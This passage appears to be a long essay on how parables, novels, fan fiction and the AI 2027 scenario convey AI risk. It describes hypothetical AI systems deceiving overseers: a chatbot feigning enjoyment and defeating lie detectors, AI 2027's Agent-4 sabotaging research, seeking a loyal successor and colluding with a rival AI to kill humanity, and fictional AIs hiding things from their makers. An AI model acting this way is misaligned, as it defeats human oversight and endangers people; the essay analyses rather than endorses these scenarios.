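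| One modest complication | User engagement | Odd inputs that set off its engagement detector more strongly than conversation does | Has other AIs send it strings of near-nonsense forever | Opioids |
| One big complication | User engagement | Angry partners over happy ones | Seeks out anger instead of delight | The peacock's tail |

The first version is another Midas story, since Mink gets exactly what its makers trained it to seek. People appear in it only because Mink still has a use for them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this version a toy example and don't expect training to go so neatly. In the other versions, Mink comes to prefer something that was merely correlated with engagement during training.

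Such a difference could stay hidden during training. Suppose Mink's preferences give a delighted human a score of 10, an artificial partner 12, and the perfect nonsense string 50. Only humans are available during training, so Mink tries to delight them, and its makers see the behaviour they wanted. A test with only human partners can't reveal the other two scores. Those scores start to matter when Mink can build its own partners, and by then it may be too powerful to correct.

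The version in which the chatbot prefers angry users needs an extra premise, because such a chatbot could provoke users during training and its makers would probably notice. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system like Mink to claim that it enjoys good conversations with people, because this keeps the company happy, and to do its best to defeat any lie detector. The claim might even be sincere, just as someone who had never heard of opioids would honestly say that she wanted ordinary things and not heroin.

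Every version assumes that Mink wants something. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argues that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. According to Lawfare's summary, the book's answer is that training a mind to succeed amounts to training it to want. A good chess engine protects its queen because doing so helps it win, whatever is going on inside it. This may be enough to explain a machine that persistently pursues one task, but Mink has tastes that persist after its job is done, and the chess example doesn't show where those would come from.

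### Is training like evolution?

Yudkowsky and Soares base Mink's tastes on human history. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and among our ancestors it produced a liking for sweet and fatty food. Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that this liking led people to eat healthily until they invented Oreos and Doritos. A small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them then became a big one.

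In this comparison, natural selection stands for gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's connections to improve its score. Having descendants stands for the score, human appetites for whatever the AI system ends up pursuing, and the supermarket for the wider choices that come with power. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a hostile essay, reduces the argument to three steps: evolution resembles the score in training, humans don't want to maximise evolution's score, and so AI systems won't want to maximise theirs. The essay objects that evolution has no goals, but grants that one can rebuild the argument without them. A bigger weakness is that the last step generalises from a single case.

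Even that case is disputed. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts copies of human genes and concludes that humans are one of evolution's great successes. People do love their children. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* replies that a modest mismatch tends to grow once a system leaves its training conditions and pursues its own ends in earnest. The book's example of sucralose, a sweetener without calories, is equally open to dispute. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that "the trouble with analogies is that they don't tell me where to stop". It points out that nobody is starving from eating Splenda instead of food, and that sugar was making people ill, so a harmless substitute brings them closer to what evolution favoured.

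The most important objection is that people steer AI training, while nobody steered human evolution. Developers choose the examples, decide what to reward, test the result in many situations and try again. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares developers to dog breeders. After ten thousand years alongside humans, dogs have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The comparison is much more encouraging than Mink, though the essay allows that superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners who played with them more.

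Breeders also get traits they never chose. People bred pugs for flat faces and got breathing problems too. A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, speaking for himself, answers the breeding objection with the example of tigers. Tigers' prey can barely distinguish orange from green, so the need to hide from them did not select against bright orange fur. Likewise, developers can only select against faults that their tests detect.

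*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the book's website, accepts the claim that training differs from evolution but argues that the differences make human-like values less likely. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four letters and so holds 2 bits, which gives about 750 megabytes for an entire body and brain. So little space favors simpler designs, and genes that make people real friends may be simpler than genes that make them fake friendship exactly when it benefits them. Gradient descent has far more space to work with. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 2 bytes each take up over a thousand times as much space as the genome. Such a model could learn many ways of sounding friendly without needing the shortcut of being a friend.

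The breeding essay draws the opposite lesson from the same difference. A dog's genome can't hold an idea as complicated as what people want from a companion, but a language model can learn that idea, and developers can then try to connect it to the model's behaviour. The two sides broadly agree that a model can represent human values, but they disagree about whether training can make it act on those values reliably, including in situations its developers never tested.

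In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She doesn't become drunk, and if she did, her predictions would get worse. The analogy is a good answer to the claim that imitating kind people must make a model kind. But companies also train a model to play one character consistently, and an actress who played a kind nurse every waking hour for forty years might be hard to tell from a kind nurse.

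### Possibility, mechanism and evidence

Both sides could keep producing analogies about animals and actresses indefinitely. The breeding essay says that no analogy can replace studying gradient descent itself, and Yudkowsky and Soares recommend using even narrow biological analogies with care. The amount of care needed depends on whether the writer wants to show that something is possible, explain how it would happen, or give evidence that it will.

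An invented story can show by itself that something is possible, but only in the weak sense that the idea is coherent. The paperclip maximiser answers someone who finds an intelligent machine with a stupid goal incoherent, but it doesn't show that anyone could build one, since an enchanted broom is just as easy to imagine. Human evolution is better evidence because it happened. This single case disproves the rule that selecting for something always produces a mind that wants it, but it can't show how often the rule fails, or that it fails under every kind of training. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this complaint about the book, saying it barely justifies its claim that AI will be seriously misaligned however people train it.

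Parables can convey a mechanism well, but they usually need some explanation alongside them. Someone who knew only the story of Mink might conclude that engagement is a bad target and that a chatbot trained to follow instructions would be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think training for that target would go wrong in the same way, but the reader has to be told this directly. Wiener followed the story of the monkey's paw with a plain explanation of this kind.

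An invented story supplies no evidence, however well it explains. By Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply her odds on a claim by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. An author could write the Mink story equally well in a world where training always worked, so the multiplier is about 1, and a reader who starts at odds of 1 to 4 should stay there. The coin experiment does supply evidence, because the agent could have followed the coin instead. The evolution analogy falls in between, since it concerns real events, but readers will disagree about how closely those events resemble training.

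Some analogies can be tested by checking what else they predict correctly. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists several parallels between evolution and AI. For example, training a model to withstand attacks tends to make it worse at other things, much as antibiotic-resistant bacteria lose out to ordinary ones when there are no antibiotics. These parallels are some reason to take the comparison seriously, but they are little evidence of what an AI system would want.

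When Changing Lanes reposted its review in 2026, the reviewer, who had found the book's case for machine wants unproven, wrote in a new note that such wants might be starting to appear. The note described a test by the AI company Anthropic in which models graded transcripts. When the models learned that a negative judgement would get a transcript's author "punished", about 74% of their judgements were positive. When a positive judgement would bring the punishment, only 3% were. If this is a want, it looks more like mercy than anything in Mink.

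## Novels and fan fiction about machine minds and human choices

The Mink parable is short, and it tells readers what the chatbot prefers without showing anything from the chatbot's point of view. A novelist has hundreds of pages, enough to make a strange mind familiar and to let a character care about two things for years before they conflict. A novelist can also end the book without telling the reader who was right. Bostrom left the sparrows' fate open, but his argument depended on readers understanding what the owl stood for.

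### Minds from inside and outside

In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), Ana, a former zookeeper, takes a job with a company that sells digients, digital creatures that live in a virtual world and learn to talk. Chiang follows her over years to ask what people owe a mind they have raised. The company fails once its customers get bored, and most of them suspend their digients. Ana keeps hers, Jax, running. Then most users leave for a newer virtual world where Jax can't run, so he has almost nobody left to meet. Moving him there would cost more than the few remaining owners can raise.

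One firm offers the money because it wants to copy the digients and alter what they find rewarding, so that the copies will love the customers who buy them. Marco, a digient raised by Ana's friend Derek, wants to accept, and Derek has to work out whether Marco is mature enough to decide. Ana is considering a job that would require her to wear a drug patch to make her bond with a different set of digients. Chiang doesn't say which of these alterations, if any, is acceptable. The story shows readers someone who keeps making sacrifices for the digients long after everyone else has stopped, whereas a parable could only have told them that they have duties to the minds they make.

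The novella contains no superintelligence and no threat to humanity. Its main technical premise is that a machine needs as many years as a child to acquire common sense, and that no company will find a shortcut. Developers have since trained language models in months on text that other people wrote, which looks very much like a shortcut. But that doesn't settle whether such a model has anything at stake, as Jax seems to.

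Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021) is narrated by a machine and raises the question of whether machines matter morally. Klara is a solar-powered Artificial Friend, bought by a mother for her sick daughter, Josie. She observes people closely but gets a lot wrong. After seeing a beggar and his dog revive in the sunshine, she concludes that the Sun can heal people if someone asks him properly, and sets out to bargain with him for Josie's life.

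First-person narration biases readers towards believing that a character is conscious, because the word "I" implies that somebody is there. Ishiguro counters this bias a little in *Klara and the Sun*. Klara's vision breaks into boxes when a scene confuses her, she hardly ever complains, and a sceptical reader could take her whole account as the output of a product designed to be devoted. Josie's mother hopes that if Josie dies, Klara could imitate her well enough to take her place. Klara later concludes that this would have failed, because what made Josie special lay in the people who loved her. Klara ends up in a scrapyard, sorting through her memories. Many readers will feel that someone has wronged her, even if they are unsure whether she is conscious.

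Klara's goodness also makes a safety problem easy to miss. She believes that a smoky machine in the street offends the Sun, so she gives up some of the fluid in her own head to wreck it, and won't tell anyone why. Her owners would approve of her goal, but a false belief leads her to destroy someone else's property in secret. Readers will probably forgive her because they know what she was thinking, but an engineer who saw only the broken machine would want to recall Klara's whole product line.

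Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes novels that come much closer to the argument about misalignment. *Crystal Society* (2016) takes place largely inside a robot called Socrates, where several minds share one body and each wants a single thing, such as knowledge, safety or more power. The narrator, Face, wants to understand humans and to have all of them adore her. She and her siblings bargain over what the robot does and hide things from the scientists who made them. Harms lets readers enjoy Face's conversation, so it takes some effort to remember that she is charming because charm gets her what she wants, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares tell their readers that Mink would claim to enjoy good conversations.

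But Face also tells the reader plainly what she wants, which developers cannot rely on a real system to do. In *Red Heart* (2025), Harms tells the story from outside the machine. The main character, a spy in a secret Chinese project to build an AI that accepts human correction, has to judge the AI, Yunna, mostly by its words and actions. This is less intimate, but closer to the position of the people who will have to decide whether to trust such a system.

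### How a Harry Potter story taught reasoning

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) has a much stronger reputation for recruiting people than any of these books, although it contains hardly any AI. Yudkowsky wrote it as fan fiction, a story that a fan sets in someone else's fictional world and usually gives away. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, he started LessWrong, a forum about clear thinking, in February 2009 and published the first chapter of HPMOR on 28 February 2010. The last of the 122 chapters came out on 14 March 2015.

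During those five years, readers waited for instalments, argued about what would happen next and made fan art. Yudkowsky rewarded some of them for their art with a small part in the story. One minor character is named after Emmett Shear, who read the chapters as they came out and was briefly chief executive of OpenAI in 2023. 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Emmett Shear Was Minor Character in HPMOR* quotes him as accepting Yudkowsky's argument for AI doom and putting the probability of doom between 5% and 50%.

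In this version of the story, Harry's adoptive father is a scientist, and Harry treats magic as something to experiment on. Yudkowsky teaches by letting his characters make mistakes that matter to them. On the train to school, Harry tells Hermione that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 follow a rule, and asks her to find it by proposing other sets of three. She tries sets she expects to fit, learns that they do, and confidently announces the wrong rule. The right one is any three numbers in rising order, and she could have found her mistake by trying a set she expected to fail. The psychologist Peter Wason devised this task in 1960. A textbook can explain it in a paragraph, but Hermione hates being wrong in front of Harry, which gives readers a reason to remember it. Harry is wrong too some chapters later, when his theory that exact pronunciation can't matter to a spell fails its first test.

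Other lessons become useful much later. Wizards in the book believe that they can only transform an object as a whole. Harry reasons that physics contains no "objects", only smaller parts that people group together, and teaches himself to transform part of one. More than eighty chapters later, he is surrounded by enemies and has only his wand. Yudkowsky stopped the story there and gave readers 60 hours to post a way out, warning that they would get a shorter and sadder ending if they failed. They succeeded, and Harry's own escape depends on transforming part of an object. Readers who took part had to search for a solution under a deadline, using facts they already had, which is closer to practising the skill than to reading about it.

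Yudkowsky's ideas about AI do appear, but mostly in references that a teenager new to those ideas would not recognize. For example, the inscription on a magic mirror, read backwards, says that it shows "your coherent extrapolated volition". Yudkowsky used this term in 2004 for what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and he proposed it as a goal for a superintelligence.

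*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) introduced some readers to AI risk indirectly, by making them curious about its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Silicon Valley's Obsession With the AI Apocalypse*, a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes how Sonia Joseph found the book at 14, when she felt out of place at her high school in suburban Massachusetts. She read it four times in her teens, then looked up Yudkowsky's other writing, which included years of argument that hostile AI could destroy humanity. She said the story "very much appeals to smart outsiders".

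### Free copies for gifted teenagers

This appeal attracted donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The movement's Long Term Future Fund pays for work on risks to humanity's future. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), its managers recommended a $28,000 grant for copies of HPMOR for about 650 participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad and the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad. That was roughly $43 a reader. The fund member who argued for the grant thought such students were exceptionally able and, unlike most adults, hadn't yet committed themselves to a university or a career, so an engaging book about scientific thinking might change what they did with their lives. He considered the team that would hand out the books the weakest part of his argument because he knew little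 about it. He supported his view of the book's effect on readers with personal observation but no data.

A separate group did something similar in Russia on a larger scale. *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian* describes a crowdfunding campaign that paid for 21,000 copies, of which 11,000 went to backers. By January 2025, according to *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, the organiser had sent the book to 1,500 winners of Russian and international olympiads, including more than 60 medallists from the international mathematics and computing contests. Another 2,126 copies had gone to libraries that asked for them, and about 6,000 were left.

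The organiser had the students' contact details but almost no time to follow up, and only emailed some of those still at school about a fellowship, which a couple of them won. One commenter wrote that the plan "screams 'cult tactic' to me". The organiser answered that people who could help with a very important problem ought to hear about it and then decide for themselves. That answer would satisfy critics of ordinary careers advice, but it fits a novel less well, since a reader can finish HPMOR without learning that there is a problem to decide about.

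 About 250 of the students also asked for a Russian translation of Russell's *Human Compatible*, which states the problem outright.

### Did the story recruit them?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and worked on the scenario AI 2027, makes the boldest claim for HPMOR's influence. He once doubted that writing it was a good use of Yudkowsky's time. He now says he keeps meeting bright MIT students who publicly credit their advisor for their interest in AI safety but privately admit that it came from the fan fiction. He thinks HPMOR won over a substantial share of the world's best science and maths undergraduates, and he half-jokingly values their labour at a few billion dollars. At $1 million a year each, $3 billion would pay 300 people for ten years, so his estimate requires HPMOR to have recruited a few hundred people who would otherwise have done something else.

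The most direct figure comes from *2012 Survey Results* (2012), in which 262 LessWrong readers, or 22.1% of those who responded, said that HPMOR had led them to the forum. Only 12.4% had come through friends. But few of the forum's readers worked on AI safety. Only 13.5% of respondents chose AI as the disaster most likely to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100, fewer than chose engineered pandemics or environmental collapse, so many people evidently joined Yudkowsky's forum without adopting his main worry.

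A later survey came closer to the people Alexander has in mind. In late 2020, the funder Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of whom worked on or were interested in projects to improve the long-term future, including AI safety. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists Yudkowsky's works among the seven influences that seemed to have helped these people most, along with those of Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer. The ranking doesn't separate the novel from Yudkowsky's essays. When respondents could also credit individuals they had talked to, they gave roughly 40% of the credit to organisations, 30% to individuals, and only about 15% to all books, blogs and other writing combined.

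Among effective altruists in general, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that 16.3% had first heard of the movement through someone they knew and 12.8% through the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The survey didn't list HPMOR as an option. These surveys are consistent with the novel having mattered a great deal to a minority, but they don't support the idea that it had more influence than friends and institutions.

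Even a perfect count of the readers who credit the book wouldn't show how many it recruited. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 gifted students read it and 40 of them later work on AI safety, while 80 of the other 8,000 do so too. All 40 may sincerely credit the book. But if the 2,000 readers would otherwise have entered the field at the same 1% rate as the other students, 20 of them would have done so anyway, and the book recruited only 20. The number recruited may be even lower, because teenagers who enjoy a very long story about experimental method were probably already more likely than their classmates to enter such a field.

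A survey of recruits would reach only those 40 readers and miss the other 1,960, including any who found Harry insufferable and avoided the whole subject afterwards. Rose acknowledges this, calling the survey "primarily data about success stories", and notes that respondents reported negative experiences more often with influences linked to LessWrong's way of thinking than with others. Credit is also hard to divide. If a reader tried HPMOR on a friend's recommendation, loved it and went on to LessWrong, the survey counted the book as the introduction, though the friend had been necessary too. Embarrassment may instead make the book's influence look smaller, since Alexander's students would presumably hide the fan fiction from a survey as well as from their advisors.

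The Russian organiser could have used the free copies to test the book's effect by drawing lots to decide which olympiad winners got one, then checking years later what both groups were doing. But with 750 students in each group, a rise from 1% to 2% would mean about 15 recruits instead of 7 or 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A book can be worth printing for the sake of eight extraordinary people even if its effect is too small to measure.

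### Robots, malice and rebellion

HPMOR's fans were a small, self-selected group, whereas nearly everyone has seen a killer robot in fiction. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and exterminate almost all of humanity. *The Terminator* (1984) showed the machines in such an uprising as metal skeletons. AI researchers have long complained that these stories teach people to look for a body, a grudge and a rebellion as the signs of dangerous AI, but the software on Ruth's complaints desk had none of these.

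The complaint became a subject of research in the late 2010s. In 2018, the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) quotes the Cambridge researcher Stephen Cave and his co-authors as finding "a tendency towards utopian or dystopian extremes" in the stories of the English-speaking West. Cave's group warned that inaccurate stories could distort both research and regulation.

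Cave and his colleague Kanta Dihal sorted the recurring plots into four hopes and four corresponding fears. With Kate Coughlan, they then asked a representative sample of the British public about all eight and reported the answers in *Scary Robots* (2019).

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| AI helps people live much longer | People lose their humanity |
| AI frees people from work | People become unnecessary |
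| AI satisfies people's desires | People prefer machines to one another |
| AI gives its owners power over enemies | AI turns its power on people |

Of the four hopes, only longer life and less work excited more people than they worried. The other two hopes and all four fears drew more concern than excitement. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. The survey is now dated, since it came before most people had used a chatbot, and few would define AI that way today.

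It is less clear that films caused the worry. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. They also cite a 2018 Gallup survey in which 76% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives. Most people had apparently stayed optimistic despite decades of films about homicidal robots. American opinion became more negative later, once people had real systems to judge.

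The critics also disagreed about which danger stories should focus on. Some thought that robot uprisings distracted the public from biased algorithms and surveillance, which were already hurting people. Others, like Russell, thought that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe by competently pursuing the wrong goal, rather than out of hatred. For this second group, *The Terminator* shows roughly the right outcome for the wrong reason, and a viewer who thinks the problem is malice may feel safe with a polite machine.

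### Chiang's case against the doom story

Chiang objects to the stories that people worried about AI tell one another. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, he discussed Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that improves itself until it covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought this AI most resembled a technology company, which pursues growth above everything else and ignores the damage. In his view, technology executives imagine superintelligence as unrestrained capitalism because that is the kind of success they know. He added that both the strawberry AI and companies lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether their goals make sense.

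Alexander put much of his reply into its title, *Maybe the Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. Explaining why someone finds an idea appealing doesn't show that the idea is false. Chiang's explanation also doesn't fit the history, since Wiener was worrying about literal-minded machines in 1960, before Silicon Valley had its name. And a machine could have the insight to understand that people object to its strawberry fields and still carry on, just as a company may understand the objections to its product and keep selling it.

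Chiang's comparison may even strengthen the case for concern. If companies already chase a narrow goal past the point where it harms people, they are poorly suited to choose the goals of something more powerful than themselves. Unlike Yudkowsky, Chiang would probably conclude that the first step is to regulate the companies. In his novella, the threat to Jax comes from firms that want a mind they can sel​l and from customers who stop paying for one, while nobody has to fear the digients.

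## Dated scenarios: how AI 2027 was written

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells month by month how a company might build a superintelligence. Unlike Chiang's novella, it can be checked against real events, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues hope readers will judge years later what they got right. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and had tried something similar before.

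### The first attempt

The work that led to AI 2027 began at an online workshop held by AI Impacts, a small think tank that tries to forecast the future of AI. The participants started a timer and wrote short stories about that future. In an interview, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo recalls that people understood the task differently. Some invented a character and described, for example, her day in 2035 with her AI husband. He and others started from the present and put dates on events. He places the workshop in 2019 but says his memory is rusty. It may have happened later, since he thinks his 2021 essay grew out of it.

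That essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", came out in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and took him roughly two months of half-time work. For each year, he guessed a plausible continuation of the year before. He had meant to go on to human-level AI and beyond, but he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026, as he wrote in *AI 2027 What Superintelligence Looks Like*. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him year by year in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table gives some of the results.

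| Guess in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training a top model costs over $100 million by 2023 | It did |
| The US restricts China's access to chips in 2024 | It did so in 2022 |
| Models write "notes to self" before answering | They do, and researchers call this chain of thought |
| Developers make AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy | They used coding, maths and web research problems instead |
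| AI propaganda and censorship split Americans into separate partisan internets by 2026 | This mostly didn't happen |

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's earlier essay had got everything right, but he also listed several errors. He said more cautiously that a reader who missed the date could take the essay for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the essay appeared, which limited what he could say in public. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write its sequel, AI 2027.

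### One period at a time

For a couple of months, Kokotajlo worked only with Eli Lifland, a top competitive forecaster. Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI policy in Washington, joined them, as did the investor Jonas Vollmer and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who knew about AI hardware. Alexander volunteered part-time. Kokotajlo estimates that the project took about five people working full-time for more than half a year.

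Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. The website says they did this once, but the printable edition says they did it "many times".

When the story reached 2027 and became strange, the team stopped writing and ran tabletop exercises, or war games, in which people play decision-makers in a crisis. They ran about 25 in all. They considered turning one game directly into the scenario but decided to use the games only for ideas. A lone author controls every character, so the characters tend to do whatever suits the plot, whereas someone playing China's president has a reason to look for a move that the author would find inconvenient.

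At the end of December 2024, the team sent out a full draft, and more than 100 people commented on it, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The other authors spent the next couple of months on these comments and the website while Alexander rewrote the text.

For politics, the team had no trend lines to extend and relied mostly on asking people in Washington. One early draft assumed California would pass SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful models. The bill failed, and the published scenario has almost no meaningful regulation. The team also had to choose a winner for the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo says nobody they asked knew, so they picked Vice President JD Vance as their best guess.

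### The story

In AI 2027, OpenBrain, an American company a few months ahead of its rivals, builds AI agents that can do AI research, so each generation speeds up work on the next. In February 2027, China steals the file containing Agent-2. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing research at about 50 times human speed, and each is better at it than any human. OpenBrain trained Agent-4 mostly by rewarding success at difficult tasks, and could check its honesty in only a few areas. As a result, Agent-4 wants to succeed and treats the company's rules as a nuisance. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

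An older model detects signs of sabotage, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with China two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, becomes a trusted adviser to most of the government and later makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart against humanity's interests. In mid-2030, the AI that the two designed together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

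In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers cut the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, question them separately, catch them contradicting one another and shut them down. The company then builds models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives and grows rich, but, according to the AI Futures Project's own summary, a small group of executives and officials controls the superintelligence. Alexander thinks "technofeudalism" would be a fair name for their rule.

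### Invented companies and real numbers

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they invented OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, to avoid singling out a real company. This also spares them a dispute about whether a particular chief executive would behave this way. Nearly everything around the two companies is real, including the White House, the *New York Times* and the Chinese nuclear power station where DeepCent moves its computers. Inventing one leading company also simplifies the story, perhaps too much. Max Harms, who wrote *Crystal Society*, objected that several companies might be nearly tied. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that most industries have a leader, and that when AI research moves fast enough, a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in ability.

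Every chapter heading in AI 2027 has a date. Five chapters cover mid-2025 to the end of 2026, each month of 2027 has its own chapter, and the race ending then goes year by year. The story therefore covers less time per chapter just when its human characters can no longer keep up. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's AIs make a year of progress in their own design every week, and its human researchers wake up further behind each morning.

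Numbers accompany the story throughout. On the website, a panel of statistics changes as the reader scrolls, and the printable edition has small charts in the margin. The footnotes show some of the arithmetic. For example, OpenBrain pays people to record themselves doing long tasks, and a footnote gives the annual cost as $4 billion, based on 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour for 2,000 hours a year.

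The authors also put their doubts in footnotes. The main text says only that the Pentagon starts contracting OpenBrain directly. In a note, they name the kind of contract but admit that they are "not at all confident" about it and wanted something specific. In another, from the AI Futures Project's list of notes, they tell readers who doubt that machines understand anything to read "understands" as "behaves as if it understands". This lets the story move quickly, but anyone who skips the notes gets a more confident forecast than the authors made. The story could also use only one date for overcoming a technical obstacle, although Lifland's estimate of how long that would take ran from two weeks to 18 months, as Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, points out.

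Most events in *AI 2027* are ordinary. The first AI agents order burritos and add up household budgets. Junior programmers can't find work, 10,000 people protest in Washington, and a White House staffer drafts a memo with a range of options. Agent-4 never breaks out of its data centre, since it expects to gain more by staying and being trusted. The people who co-wrote satellite disasters with the As-If Machine complained about the scale of the damage. *AI 2027* describes something far larger, but it gets there through many steps, several of the most important of which are meetings, and each step is only a little odder than the last.

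AI 2027 makes little use of character, one of the novelist's main tools. The president, the chief executive and the safety team have no names, families or inner conflicts, so readers have hardly anyone to identify with. The scenario describes Agent-4's motives more fully than any person's, and compares the AI to a chief executive who obeys regulations but dreams of the day someone abolishes them.

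### Is it fiction?

People often dismissed *AI 2027* as science fiction. Kokotajlo answers that most authors write fiction to entertain or to prove a point, whereas his team was trying to guess what would happen. He considers most fiction "dangerous to learn from" because its authors aren't trying to represent reality correctly. The team also took bets on the scenario. One sceptic, Jan Kulveit, risked $800 to win $100 by betting that the scenario would prove less accurate than the 2021 essay.

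Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo defends this by saying the others had already settled what happens, and Alexander changed only how it reads. That is a good defence when scoring the forecast, because style doesn't affect whether a prediction comes true, but readers may find a well-told sequence of events more likely than the same sequence in a table. The students Green and Brock studied were about equally absorbed and persuaded whether a story was labelled as news or as fiction, so calling this one a forecast may not change how carefully people read it.

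The events weren't purely predictions either. The team says it had no particular ending in mind when it wrote the race branch. It wrote the slowdown branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and found this harder. For example, a commenter, Wei Dai, asked why Agent-4 would let people lock its shared memory without a fight, since it handled OpenBrain's computer security and could see that they suspected it. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He said he had thought of it earlier but left the story alone because there were ways it could make sense. Agent-4 might have been brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or the committee might have acted out of its sight. Novelists fix plot holes in much the same way. He added that readers who weren't satisfied could count this against the plausibility of the slowdown ending. By his own definition, then, the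 slowdown ending is less of a forecast and more of a fiction than the race ending.

Inference Magazine's reviewer went further and suspected that the whole scenario was a rationalisation, worked out backwards from an expected ending. The authors deny this, and readers can't tell from the text alone who is right. The reviewer recommended reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction.

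### What the authors learned

Kokotajlo thinks writing a scenario is worthwhile even if nobody reads it, because it raises questions the writer would otherwise miss. In his favourite example, from a war game, AIs slightly smarter than people were doing all the research when someone suggested asking the AIs to build a lie detector that worked on humans. The team thought this was probably possible, which changed the rest of the game.

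The American and Chinese presidents had been discussing a treaty that neither side could trust. With the detector, each country could ask the other's leaders every day whether they knew of any cheating. A government could then break the treaty only if nobody in its chain of command noticed, so signing became much less risky. But the American president also began using the detector to test people's loyalty. Many turned out to have been pretending, which set off a coup and a countercoup.

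The exercise suggests that such a detector might make a treaty possible and wreck a government within the same few months, though it provides no evidence that anyone could build one. The authors hadn't thought of this combination of effects while writing, and would have struggled to infer it from a trend line.

An earlier example came from writing alone. While working on "What 2026 Looks Like", Kokotajlo reached the years when everyone would be talking to chatbots, and realised that people would ask them about their feelings. He guessed that companies would train the chatbots to give a dull official answer and that customers would then demand more personality. He told Collier that he only thought of the question because he had got to that part of the story. Writing can also reveal that a future that seemed plausible has holes the writer can't fix.

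All this is his own account, and nobody has compared his method with other ways of thinking about the future. But it takes little time to try. At later workshops, the team gave people three hours to write a scenario, then taped the scenarios to a wall in order from fastest change to slowest. Two people who disagree about AI in general terms can compare their scenarios and find the month when they start to differ.

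### Who read it

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo also appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, recommended the scenario in a comment that the team put on its front page. The audience figures come from the team and leave out the later video version. They measure attention, since a visitor who left early counts the same as one who read both endings.

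The best-known reader of *AI 2027* is Vice President JD Vance. On 15 May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published an interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Six days later, he published his interview with Vance in Rome, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*. A critical essay, *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, quotes Vance as telling Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". Vance didn't name the paper, but the timing leaves little doubt that he meant *AI 2027*, in which he wins the next presidential election. His remark shows that the scenario reached him, but not that he agreed with it or changed any policy because of it.

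The critical essay uses that interview to argue that people broadly took the scenario as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI. One reader's reaction can't establish how people in general took it. Still, the plot makes this reading easy, since China steals OpenBrain's model and someone brings up China's progress whenever caution is discussed. The authors meant the race to be part of what goes wrong. Kokotajlo worries that AI companies will quote the scenario to investors or use it to excuse cutting corners on safety. He thinks they would find other excuses without it, but says the worry keeps him up at night a bit.

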